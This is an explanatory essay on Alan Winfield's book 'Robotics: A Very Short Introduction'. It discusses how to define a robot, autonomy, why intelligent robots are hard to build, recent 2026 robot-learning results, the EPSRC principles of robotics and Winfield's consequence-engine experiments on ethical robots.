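# Alan Winfield's "Robotics: A Very Short Introduction" (2012)

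## What is the book, and what does it count as a robot?

*Robotics: A Very Short Introduction* is a popular-science book by the British engineer Alan Winfield. Oxford University Press published it on 27 September 2012 as number 330 in Very Short Introductions, a series of pocket-sized paperbacks by specialists for general readers. It has 143 pages, including the reading list and index.

Winfield came to robotics from digital communications. According to *Alan Winfield*, a profile from the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol, he took a PhD in that field at Hull in 1984, then co-founded and led a company until 1992, when he joined UWE. There he co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. He wrote the book while holding a Senior Media Fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research. The fellowship supported his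 work with the press and the public on the theme "Intelligent Robots in Science and Society".

Winfield starts by contrasting what robots do now, such as assembling cars and washing machines, moving goods around internet retailers' warehouses and exploring other planets, with what people once expected of them. In the 1950s and 60s, scientists, engineers and the public widely expected intelligent robots to be butlers, companions or co-workers by the turn of the century, but those robots never came. Oxford University Press therefore describes robotics as "both a success story and a disappointment". Winfield partly blames fiction for the disappointment. In the Science Museum's *In Interview* (2011), he said people had learned from books and films to expect something else, so roboticists have to explain why their field has "failed", "which of course it hasn't!"

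Winfield admits in the preface that the book is a personal view, and his choice of examples reflects this, since several of the robots on his companion web page came from his own laboratory. The table shows the six chapters and the robots he lists for each. Some library catalogues and the publisher's Japanese site still list earlier chapter titles.

| Chapter | Title in the printed book | Earlier title | Robots on the companion page (selection) |
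|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is a robot? | Where are the intelligent robots? | e-puck; Grey Walter's tortoise |
| 2 | What robots do now | Working robots: what robots do now | Lego Mindstorms NXT |
| 3 | Biological robotics | Biological robotics | EcoBot III, with an artificial digestive system; Scratchbot, with artificial whiskers |
| 4 | Humanoid and android robots | Becoming human: humanoid and android robots | Kismet, an expressive head; Paro, a robot baby seal |
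| 5 | Robot swarms, evolution, and symbiosis | Trends in robotics research: new approaches | Swarmanoid, a team of unlike robots that fetches a book from a shelf |
| 6 | Robotic futures | Robotic futures | none |

### Taking a robot apart

Much of chapter 1 examines the e-puck, a small wheeled robot for teaching. Winfield breaks it down into sensing, signalling, moving, intelligence and energy, all integrated into a body. Each part has a counterpart in an animal. The publisher's longer blurb, reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, likens the camera to eyes and the microcomputer to a brain.

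Winfield's earlier technical article, *Foraging Robots* (2009), suggests why one classroom robot, the e-puck, can stand for all the others. It lists what any robot needs to search for objects and bring them back: sensors to avoid obstacles and find the objects, actuators (the motors and grippers that move the robot and hold its load), a control system with at least some basic reflexes, and a way to manage its power. Such a robot normally also carries a radio link to an operator or to other robots. The e-puck has very nearly the same parts. *Foraging Robots* adds that the arrangement of sub-systems may follow a standard pattern, while the robot's shape varies a great deal with its surroundings and its job. A reader who understands the e-puck can therefore compare its parts with those of a factory arm or a Mars rover.

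The other example in chapter 1 is a much older pair of wheeled "tortoises", Elsie and Elmer, which the neurophysiologist Grey Walter demonstrated in a BBC newsreel in about 1949. Winfield showed old film of a tortoise at a talk when the book was new, and a writer for the Society for Computers and Law (SCL) thought it looked like a copper kettle moving "intelligently" around the floor. The tortoises had no computer, only simple valve circuits linking their sensors to their motors, so they don't fit easily into one of the definitions that follow.

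### Three definitions

Winfield defines a robot in three ways:

- an artificial device that can sense its environment and can "purposefully act on or in" it;
- an embodied artificial intelligence;
- a machine that can autonomously carry out useful work.

The sensing definition grew out of a narrower one in Winfield's 2009 article, which treated "robot" and "mobile robot" as the same thing. That definition required a man-made device or vehicle that senses its surroundings, moves through them and acts on them with a purpose. The book's version drops the reference to vehicles and the requirement to travel, so a machine bolted to the floor can qualify. Both versions depend heavily on the word "purposefully", because a thermostat senses the temperature and switches the boiler on, but few people would call it a robot.

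Winfield defines a robot as an embodied artificial intelligence, meaning one with a physical body through which it senses and acts on the world. He explains that the AI gives the robot its "purposefulness of action, its cognition", and that without it the robot would be "just a useless mechanical shell". The AI is software running in the robot's microcomputer, so software is to hardware as mind is to body.

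Six months after publication, Winfield criticised that comparison in a blog post, *Robotics has a new kind of Cartesian Dualism* (2013), which quotes the passage from his book. He argued that roboticists were dividing the robot into software and hardware in the same unhelpful way that Descartes had divided the person into mind and body. In his view, they should treat a robot as a whole rather than as a body "with added AI" or an AI with added motors and sensors.

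The criticism is fair, and his own examples support it. Grey Walter's tortoises had no software to separate from the hardware. A Braitenberg vehicle, an imaginary robot that Winfield includes in the glossary of the 2009 article, has none either. Its left light sensor connects directly to its right wheel and its right sensor to its left wheel, so it steers towards a lamp. It behaves as if it wanted the light, but no part of it is the AI. The objection weakens the explanation, though, not the definition. Winfield gave all three definitions again in Robohub's *Why is it so difficult to define ‘robot’?* (2016), a roundtable on a robotics news site, where he also called robotics "the physically substantiated bit of AI". On this view, a robot differs from a computer on a desk because it has a body.

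### Automatic and autonomous

The definition by useful work depends on the word "autonomously", and Winfield places robots on a scale of autonomy. A person controls a tele-operated robot from a distance, a semi-autonomous robot needs some supervision, and a fully autonomous robot carries out its whole mission without human control. A robot's place on the scale reflects the degree to which it can, in the words of the 2009 glossary, "make its own decisions about which actions to take next".

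Even a robot at the autonomous end has only what Winfield calls control autonomy, which means that it carries out a task without human intervention, but a human has set the task. This is a much weaker idea of autonomy than the one philosophers apply to people.

In the 2009 article, for example, Winfield models a foraging robot as a machine that is always in one of four states: searching, grabbing, homing or depositing. It searches until its sensors find an item, then grabs the item, finds its way home, puts the item down and starts searching again. If it never finds anything, it searches forever. A person decided that the robot should collect things and where it should take them, but when it turns for home depends on what it comes across.

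An automatic machine runs through a fixed, preprogrammed sequence whatever its surroundings. If an engineer programmed the same robot to drive two metres forward, close its gripper and drive back, it would be automatic, and it would return with an empty gripper if someone had moved the object. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) still draw this contrast in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. They define autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. They contrast it with "rigid industrial automation", arguing that nobody can specify in advance everything a self-driving car or a delivery robot will have to do.

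In a May 2013 talk, *New Robotics and new opportunities*, Winfield called it a myth that full autonomy is the ideal end state of robotics. He argued for robots that pass smoothly between tele-operation and semi-autonomy, which he called dynamic autonomy. In *The next big thing(s) in Robotics*, a 2014 essay for the innovation foundation Nesta, he described how this would work. The robot would act alone some of the time and ask for help when it could not work out what to do next, while the human operator provided the high-level intelligence.

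### Where the definitions strain

Read strictly, all three definitions exclude the most familiar robot, the assembly-line arm. Such an arm often has no sensors for its environment. It repeats a fixed sequence of movements, which works because engineers have arranged the production line so that little unexpected can happen. It therefore has hardly any intelligence to embody, and its useful work is automatic rather than autonomous. Winfield nevertheless calls these arms the workhorses of robotics.

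The book's useful-work definition of a robot is a machine that can "autonomously" carry out useful work, but Robohub's write-up of the roundtable uses "automatically" instead. Under Robohub's wording, a factory arm is plainly a robot, but so is a dishwasher. Neither qualifies under the book's wording.

Some people would accept that result. The SCL writer went to Winfield's talk doubting that robots had built his car. He called what happens in a car factory "structured automation", thought a robot must apply some intelligence, and hoped the new book would tell him where to draw the line. Read strictly, the definitions put the line about where he had already drawn it. But in the Nesta essay, Winfield himself treats assembly-line robots as the first wave of robotics.

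A tele-operated submarine carries cameras and may have manipulators, so it senses and acts, but its purpose comes from the pilot at the surface. Winfield calls such machines, which explore the seabed and repair oil wells, "neither intelligent nor autonomous", but still considers them successful and important robots. They are included by definition in the 2009 glossary, under which a robot may be fully autonomous, semi-autonomous or tele-operated. Only the sensing definition can cover the submarine, and only if a robot's purpose can come from a person.

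These two cases bear on the puzzle at the start of the book. The great successes of robotics were in factories and on Mars, and Winfield classes the Mars rovers as tele-operated robots, "the rock-stars" of the kind. So his definitions fit the successful robots worst. They better describe the robot that people were promised in the 1950s and 60s, which had a body, a purpose and some intelligence of its own. This is a reason to read the definitions more as a statement of what robotics is aiming at than as a test of which machines are robots.

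### The 2016 roundtable

Other roboticists at the Robohub roundtable doubted that such a test was worth having. Sabine Hauert, who works on robot swarms, asked whether a tiny DNA machine that senses its environment and reacts by changing shape is a robot, and whether it matters. By the sensing definition it probably is, if changing shape counts as acting with a purpose. Hauert worried that a narrow definition could discourage research that crosses disciplines. She also pointed out that a remote-controlled telepresence robot may steer itself around obstacles, so a single machine can operate at two levels of autonomy.

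Andra Keay went further, concluding after looking at the question across many disciplines that any definition of a robot depends on the field and the stage of technology. She half-jokingly defined a robot as "anything that doesn't work well, yet", because once the machine does its job, people call it a vacuum cleaner or a car. *Robotic capabilities framework* (2025) gives her some support. It still describes a lack of consensus in the literature, and the research group behind it had to negotiate a working definition among its own members. Their definition is close to Winfield's, covering physical, artificial agents that sense, reason and act, but it adds that a robot must change its behaviour in response to what it senses.

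Robohub also asked its readers what they counted as robots, and 78 replied.

| Machine | Share of readers |
|---|---|
| Industrial robotic arm | 92% said it is a robot |
| Driverless truck | 89% said it is a robot |
| Humanoid | 88% said it is a robot |
| AlphaGo | 65% said it is not a robot |
| Synthetic bacteria | 66% said they are not robots |
| Washing machine | 79% said it is not a robot |
| Alarm clock | 93% said it is not a robot |
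| Mobile phone | 94% said it is not a robot |

The respondents were a small group of people who read a robotics website and chose to answer, so the figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks, and a gap of four percentage points amounts to three readers. Some of the differences are too large to be explained by the small sample. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the month before, was among the most impressive AI systems of its day, but it has no body, and most respondents agreed with Winfield that it is not a robot.

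The readers disagreed with Winfield about the factory arm. A simple washing machine and an assembly-line arm both run through fixed programmes, yet the readers counted only the arm as a robot. None of Winfield's definitions explains the difference. *Talking with Robots* (2019) quotes a more conventional engineering definition, which it calls typical, that explains it better. That definition requires a mechanism "programmable in two or more axes", which fits a jointed arm but not a drum that only spins. However, it also requires "a degree of autonomy", so the arm might still not qualify. *Talking with Robots* also recalls that Joseph Engelberger, who developed the first industrial robot in the United States, said he could not define a robot but knew one when he saw one.

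Winfield told the roundtable that anyone who wants to regulate robotics will need precise definitions, and that each domain will need its own because robotics will be regulated domain by domain. A law on autonomous cars, for example, must define an autonomous car, but it doesn't have to decide whether Hauert's DNA machine is a robot.

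## Why does the book say intelligent robots are hard to build?

The robots that worked best in 2012 worked in places people had arranged for them. In chapter 2 Winfield describes assembly-line arms, which repeat the same path to within a millimetre. An arm can do this without vision because the line brings each part to the same spot in the same orientation. Such a factory is a structured environment, one designed around the robot. Homes, streets and busy offices are unstructured because nobody designed them for robots.

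Hospitals fall somewhere in between. TUG, a robot porter, finds its way along hospital corridors using a laser that measures the distance to the walls in many directions. Its software then searches a stored map for the place where the walls would lie at those distances. Staff and patients get in the way, but the walls don't move, and TUG has its map before it sets off. Without one, it would have to build a map while working out its own position on it, which Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, counts as a form of learning.

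### The robot vacuum cleaner

The robot vacuum cleaner can cope with a living room, even though the room is an unstructured environment. Winfield describes it as a machine with five preprogrammed behaviours. It drives forward until it meets an obstacle, turns through a random angle, and repeats. This random walk eventually covers the floor.

If each straight run has a 2% chance of crossing a particular patch of carpet, the chance that the robot has missed the patch is about 13% after 100 runs (0.98^100) and under 2% after 200. By then the robot has crossed much of the room many times, which wastes time and battery but doesn't harm the carpet.

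The vacuum cleaner has what Winfield calls control autonomy, but he ranks its intelligence at the bottom. It learns nothing, so it will bump into the same table leg on its hundredth cleaning as on its first.

Winfield can rank robots at or near the bottom for intelligence, even though he denies that intelligence has a single scale, because a machine can come last, or close to it, on every scale anyone proposes. On his blog, Winfield (2011) had compared animal brains on several measures and found that which animal came first depended on the measure. Dolphins had the most folded cortex, while humans had the most connections per neuron. For robots, he knew of no measure that could compare a vacuum cleaner with a toy dog.

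In the 2017 paper, Winfield divided intelligence into four kinds.

| Kind of intelligence | What it covers | One of Winfield's robot examples |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | What the body contributes to behaviour | A Mars rover whose wheel mountings flex to let it cross rocks |
| Swarm | Group behaviour that arises without a leader | e-pucks that flock |
| Individual | Instinctive responses, and anything the robot learns by itself | A driverless car |
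| Social | Learning from others, by imitation or instruction | An e-puck that copies another's way to a goal |

He then guessed scores for a few robots and animals. No robot scored on more than two kinds of intelligence, while the crocodile, the ant and the human each scored on at least three. He admits the scores are crude, so they illustrate his view more than they support it. His explanation, which is more useful, is that laboratories usually work on one kind at a time, and few if any try to combine them all in one robot.

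### Behaving as if intelligent

Winfield also thinks that a robot that behaves as if it is intelligent really is intelligent, within the narrow scope of that behaviour. He compares it to an aeroplane, which really flies, though not in the way a bird does.

Winfield had only recently come round to this view. In *Machine intelligence* (Winfield, 2011), he looked back on a festival debate with the philosophers Peter Hacker and Hilary Lawson, among others. For about ten years he had thought of robots as increasingly faithful imitations of intelligence. During the debate he realised that thinking of them this way conceded Hacker's point that a machine can never be truly intelligent.

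In the post, Winfield defends his new position first by challenging readers to name something intelligence requires that living things have and a machine could not. Possible answers include evolution, social life and a childhood, but engineers can evolve robots, and researchers are working on robots with some equivalent of the other two. He also argues that we judge whether people and animals are intelligent by what they do, without looking inside their brains, so it is inconsistent to set robots a different test.

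The obvious objection is that a machine might get the right result by a trick. One reader commented under the post that if a person passes a test that way, we blame the test, and we should do the same with a computer. Another pointed out that scientists look at brain structure as well as behaviour. Winfield's argument from testing shows that behaviour is our evidence for intelligence, but it doesn't show that they are the same thing. A doctor may likewise treat a fever as evidence of an infection without thinking the fever is the infection. The aeroplane comparison doesn't show it either, because flying is plainly something a machine does, and whether intelligence is like that is disputed.

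Winfield concedes in the book that his view is controversial. When the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015) replied to his post, he answered that they might both find machine intelligence unremarkable, but they were not typical, and many people in his audiences found it surprising or alarming.

Winfield's explanation for why we don't have robot butlers doesn't depend on who is right, because a robot that drops the crockery is no use as a butler, whatever we call the ability it lacks.

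### Why robots have to learn

Winfield's name for what it lacks is general problem-solving intelligence, the ability to learn, alone or from others, and to apply the lesson to new situations. His argument runs as follows:

1. A robot's behaviour is either preprogrammed or learned.
2. Nobody can anticipate every event in an unstructured environment, so nobody can preprogram a response to every event.
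3. An intelligent robot in such an environment must therefore learn.
4. Learning has proved much harder to build into robots than researchers expected.

Winfield illustrates the difficulty with the task of lifting a coffee cup. If the cup is always in the same place with its handle pointing the same way, an engineer can program the movements and a factory arm can repeat them. In a kitchen, the handle may face the wall, or the cup may be full, made of paper, or behind the milk. Each of these changes where the fingers should go and how hard they should press. A programmer can add a rule for each case, but there will always be more cases.

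The third step of the argument doesn't follow from the second without a further premise, that the right action depends on the details of the situation and a wrong one does some harm. The vacuum cleaner's programmers had never seen the rooms it would clean, but one fixed rule was enough because a random turn is an acceptable response to almost any obstacle. The premise is true of coffee cups and of most of what a butler does but not of vacuuming, which is presumably why the first successful household robot cleaned floors.

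The 2017 paper uses a scheme by the philosopher Daniel Dennett to help explain why learning was so hard. Dennett sorted creatures by how they find out what works. Skinnerian creatures try actions and repeat the successful ones. A robot that learned to lift cups this way would break many of them. Popperian creatures reject bad actions before trying them, but they need an internal model of what each action would do. Gregorian creatures use tools and language to take over what others have learned.

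Even simple imitation requires a robot to work out which motor commands would reproduce what it watched someone do. Researchers call this the correspondence problem, and it is difficult when a robot with a gripper has to copy a person with five fingers.

Winfield also thought the research was badly organised for the job. He recalls in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* that a project called Robot Companions might have tackled the difficult problems together. It was shortlisted for ten years of European Union funding but did not receive it.

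### What the body contributes

In Winfield's view, software only partly explains what a robot does, because behaviour emerges from the body, the software and the surroundings together. The tortoises in chapter 1 show that very simple robots can behave in complex ways.

Each of Grey Walter's tortoises had just two artificial nerve cells. Its light sensor turned with the front wheel, so the tortoise scanned the room as it crawled. A moderate light drew it forward, a dazzling one made it veer off, and a knock on the shell made it push and turn until it was free. Walter put a bright lamp in the hutch where the tortoises recharged. A tortoise with a full battery came near the hutch and then turned away from the glare. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the lamp had the effect of a moderate light and the tortoise went in. No part of the circuit held an instruction to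 go home, though an onlooker would have said the tortoise went home because it was hungry.

A well-chosen body can also simplify a robot's software and reduce how much the robot must learn. One example in Winfield's 2017 paper is a gripper made from a balloon full of coffee grounds. The balloon moulds itself around an object, then a pump draws out the air and the grounds lock solid. The gripper can pick up a wide range of things, and it has no fingers to control.

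Chapter 3 covers biologically inspired robots, whose designs borrow from animals. Scratchbot has artificial whiskers that it sweeps back and forth as a rat does, so it has to move in order to sense. EcoBot III has an artificial digestive system and microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electricity. It is an early step toward a robot that feeds itself, whereas the vacuum cleaner relies on a charging dock. Winfield later observed that every animal has to find food, avoid predators and find a mate, and that no robot had even a small fraction of those skills.

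The evolved robots in chapter 5 show that the first step of the argument omits a third source of behaviour, evolution. Evolutionary robotics begins with a population of random designs, tests them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. In the Golem project, researchers used simulated evolution to design both a robot's body and the artificial neural network that controlled it, then built the best individual. Nobody programmed Golem's way of moving, and Golem didn't learn it during its lifetime. Evolution doesn't remove the difficulty with unstructured environments, though, because an evolved instinct suits the conditions in which earlier generations did well, and a new kitchen may not resemble them.

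### The argument in 2026

Learned models now control robots, including some on factory floors. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. A Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives its success rate as 96% but adds that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.

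Robots are already common in car factories, though, and this one had been trained for the job. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, credited a few weeks of further training with a marked improvement. The loose brackets are new, because an arm that repeats one path needs each part in a known position, while Apollo 2 had to handle the brackets as they lay.

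Winfield's coffee cup is a better test. Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier model that could work out a two-finger grasp for a mug's handle and a safe path towards it. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports results for a similar task, taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table. The previous model succeeded in 29% of attempts and Gemini Robotics 2.5 in 75%. That is a big improvement, but failing with one cup in four would still be unacceptable in a butler.

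These results show that learning works, but not that preprogramming would have done worse. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) makes that comparison on the same robot. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, controlled a two-armed robot from what it saw, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts. A classical control system succeeded in 30%. When Astra could only choose from a menu of predefined movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task. This was a small test by a company that sells AI training data, but the pattern fits Winfield's argument, since even a clever system with a fixed list of movements is limited to those that somebody thought of in advance.

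Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes close to testing general problem-solving intelligence as the book defines it. Each language model controlled a simulated humanoid and had five practice runs at each of ten tasks. It could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and was perfect at playing a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

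Real robots are improving quickly too. The robotics company XDOF tests two-armed robots on 16 tasks, repeating each one 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% on this test, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines several benchmarks, still finds that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

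Robots in unstructured environments seem to need learning, as Winfield argued. His fourth step holds up less well today, because learning has recently proved easier than people expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require a sense of force, but robots did both with cameras alone, after more demonstrations. A person performs the task hundreds of times by controlling the robot remotely, and a model learns from the recordings. This largely avoids the correspondence problem, because the teacher is using the robot's body.

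### Does intelligence need a body?

Evidence from 2026 counts against the much stronger claim that nothing can be intelligent without a body. In November, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, which has no body. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If behaving intelligently is being intelligent, as Winfield holds, then Claude is intelligent at least within mathematics.

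An AI also doesn't seem to need a body of its own before it can learn to use one. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth version, the painting was remarkably good. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Someone who thinks bodies are essential could reply that these models learned from text and pictures made by people, who do have bodies. That may be true of where the models' knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system needs its own body.

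The book makes the claim about learning, not the stronger claim that every AI needs a body. Winfield describes a robot as an AI "with a physical body", and the qualification would be pointless if every AI had to have one. His remarks on embodiment concern robots, whose behaviour depends on the body as well as the software. Tests by Anthropic earlier in 2026 support him on this. Language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the body.

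## What does the book say about robot safety and ethics?

Winfield outlines the safety, trustworthiness and ethics of robots in chapter 4 rather than giving ethics its own chapter. That chapter covers humanoid robots, which have roughly human-shaped bodies, and androids, which are meant to pass for real people. He also writes in the preface that the book should equip readers to judge what robots should not be like.

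One of the two warnings in Chapter 1 is the story of the golem, the artificial servant of Jewish legend, which obeys commands so literally that the results are disastrous. Winfield thinks modern robots share this fault. If someone starts a robot vacuum cleaner while a child's jigsaw is on the carpet, it will clean up the jigsaw. A robot can do damage without malice if an order leaves out something the owner thought too obvious to mention.

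Winfield's other warning is the cruise missile, which he calls a "chilling" example of an autonomous robot. It flies its whole mission without a pilot, but people choose the target, so it has only what he calls control autonomy. As with the golem, which is given a careless order, the trouble starts with the person who gives the order.

### Faces that promise too much

A factory can fence off a dangerous robot arm, but this doesn't work for a humanoid that has to share a room with people. A humanoid's appearance also affects what those people believe about it. Winfield's companion page lists the robots that illustrate chapter 4. Kismet is an expressive head for research on human-robot social interaction. Jules, from Hanson Robotics, is a much more lifelike head, and videos show it laughing and saying goodbye. Paro is a robot baby seal.

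A robot like Jules can fall into the uncanny valley, which chapter 4 illustrates with a figure. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori coined the term in 1970. People tend to like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it seems almost human and they find it eerie. The Goethe-Institut describes an experiment in which the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed people a robot called Kaspar, either with its wiring visible or with a humanlike face. Those who saw the face rated Kaspar as more likely to have feelings and found it more unnerving.

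Gray and Wegner found that the face that unsettled people also made them readier to believe that Kaspar could feel, which suggests that the eerie feeling isn't a sign that people have seen through the machine. Paro probably doesn't even cause that feeling. It isn't close to human, and few people have handled a real baby seal, so few would notice where the copy goes wrong.

Winfield objects strongly to androids because their brains don't match their bodies. A face like Jules's leads people to expect a mind, which no robot has. He told the Australian engineering magazine Create Digital that he gets "very angry" about colleagues who work on androids.

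Winfield has a similar worry about robot pets. In *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, an interview for the electronics magazine Elektor, he imagines a pet that behaves as if it cares for its owner, and the owner comes to care for it. An unscrupulous manufacturer could then demand extra money to stop the pet from "dying". He calls this the Tamagotchi effect, after the electronic toy that needed constant attention.

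Winfield holds that a robot that behaves as if it is intelligent really is intelligent, so he needs a reason why behaving affectionately isn't enough for real affection. The natural answer is that caring about someone involves feeling something, while solving a problem may not. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the argument from behaviour can't settle every question about a robot's mind.

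### The EPSRC Principles

In 2010, Winfield helped to write rules that cover this kind of deception. He co-organised a workshop for the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the EPSRC, the research council that had awarded him his media fellowship. The participants drafted five principles of robotics, which they published online in 2011 and in a journal in 2017 (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, *Principles of robotics*).

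The starting point is that robots are tools, so the people who design, sell and use them are responsible for what the robots do. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov instead addressed his three laws to the robots themselves. According to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), the group intended its first three principles to correct Asimov's laws. The table compares the principles, as given in Winfield's *The Ethical Roboticist*, with the laws, as given in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020).

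| | Asimov: what the robot must do | EPSRC: what people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing | Don't design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security |
| 2 | Obey human orders, unless that breaks the first law | Accept that humans are the responsible agents, and make robots comply with the law and with rights such as privacy, as far as practicable |
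| 3 | Protect itself, unless that breaks the first two laws | Treat robots as products, and design them to be safe and secure |
| 4 | – | Don't use deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users, and make it plain that the robot is a machine |
| 5 | – | Make clear which person is legally responsible for the robot |

A robot can follow Asimov's laws only if it can recognise harm and understand orders. The Principles don't require the robot to do anything, so they apply equally to a vacuum cleaner that can do neither. But they are only as strict as the people who wrote them wanted them to be, and their exception for national security lets a government build the cruise missile that Winfield finds chilling.

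The fourth principle is also open to argument. A robot seal that soothes a lonely patient may deceive the patient, but it isn't obvious that it exploits anyone. The robot pet that has to be paid for to stay alive plainly exploits people. A designer could break the principle's first half, on exploitation, with the pet, but could break only the second half, on transparency, with the seal, by hiding the fact that it is a machine.

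Bryson recalls that the academics at the workshop agreed that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots. People are so eager to see themselves in machines that a company or government could make its own decisions and set up a robot to take the blame. On this account, one reason to call robots tools is to rule out that excuse. If a care robot drops a patient, the firm that sold it can't escape responsibility by saying that the robot made a mistake.

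In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, the philosopher Paula Boddington (2016) questioned whether the premise settles as much as it seems to. She argued that giving a person's job to a robot may affect how we assign responsibility, and that existing law may have to develop in response. She also thought the Principles might need to separate the ethics of designing a robot from the ethics of using one.

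Bryson (2017), in the journal version of *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, defended the group's approach. She replied that the Principles are partly a design specification for robots that British law can treat as products, not a description of every robot imaginable. By this reasoning, somebody might one day build a robot that was more than a tool, but manufacturers shouldn't sell one.

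This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a clever enough robot would be responsible for its actions. It doesn't really answer Boddington, because the problem Boddington raises exists even if every robot is a tool. When an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm, one company had made the model, another had made the arm, and a third party had put them together and given the order. If the arm had hurt someone, the fifth principle would have required that a person be responsible, but it wouldn't have helped a court decide which of the three parties that was.

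### A robot that predicts harm

Winfield then tried to build a robot that followed something like Asimov's first law after all. In a talk at Cranfield University, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, he recalled that he had thought this impossible until 2014 (Winfield, 2025). He changed his mind by thinking about a simple case. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably try to stop them. That takes both good will and the ability to predict what will happen if you don't.

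Robotics already had a tool for making such predictions. Engineers test their code in a simulator before they run it on a real robot. In *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014), he made the case for putting a simulation of the robot and its surroundings inside the robot itself, as a route to safer machines. His team called their version a consequence engine. It works like this:

1. The engine takes each action open to the robot and simulates what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby.
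2. It scores each outcome for each of them. In the scheme that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, safety scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.
3. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot can take any action that is safe for itself.
4. Otherwise, it must take the action that is least dangerous for the human.

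Suppose there is a hole ahead of the robot and a person is walking towards it from the right. The scores would be roughly as follows.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |

If it were alone, the robot would stand still or turn left. Here the human's scores differ, so the robot has to turn right and risk a collision. The real program instead added up weighted scores for danger, distance from the human and progress towards the robot's own goal, then chose the action with the highest total.

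Christian Blum programmed the experiment with e-pucks, the small teaching robots from chapter 1, and Winfield (2014) described the results in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. One e-puck had the engine. Another stood in for the human and drove straight at a "hole", a marked area of floor that it couldn't detect. In every run, the first robot left its route and cut across the other's path, and the other's ordinary obstacle avoidance made it turn away.

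The team then added a second stand-in, so that two "humans" were heading for the hole at about the same time. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times and both of them 3 times. In the other 14 runs (42%), it saved neither, although it had time to reach one. Videos showed it starting towards one, detecting the other and turning round. The engine ran through about 30 possible actions every half a second, and nothing committed the robot to its last decision.

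The team had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing whom to save, partly because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. But the robot could have dithered less even without one. A reader of his blog pointed out that Asimov had dealt with the problem in a novel, where a robot facing two equal evils picks one at random and sticks to it. This rule doesn't favour either victim. It would need an exception for a rescue that had become hopeless, which would be an engineer's job to write.

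Dennis and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove that such a robot would behave properly. They rebuilt the engine for a simulated world of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, where a computer could check every possible sequence of events. They couldn't prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person who needed help. But they did prove that a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

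The proof shows that the robot decides correctly given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true. In a real street, the robot might fail to see the hole. The check was also possible only with the world reduced to a grid, which is a version of the difficulty Winfield describes with unstructured environments.

### Is it ethical?

Winfield makes only modest claims for the robot's morals, calling it "minimally ethical". He told an interviewer in Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield* that people can choose whether to behave ethically, while his robots are "hard-wired to behave in the way they do". A philosopher he quotes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* was willing to say that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action, which is a weaker claim than saying it can work out the right thing to do.

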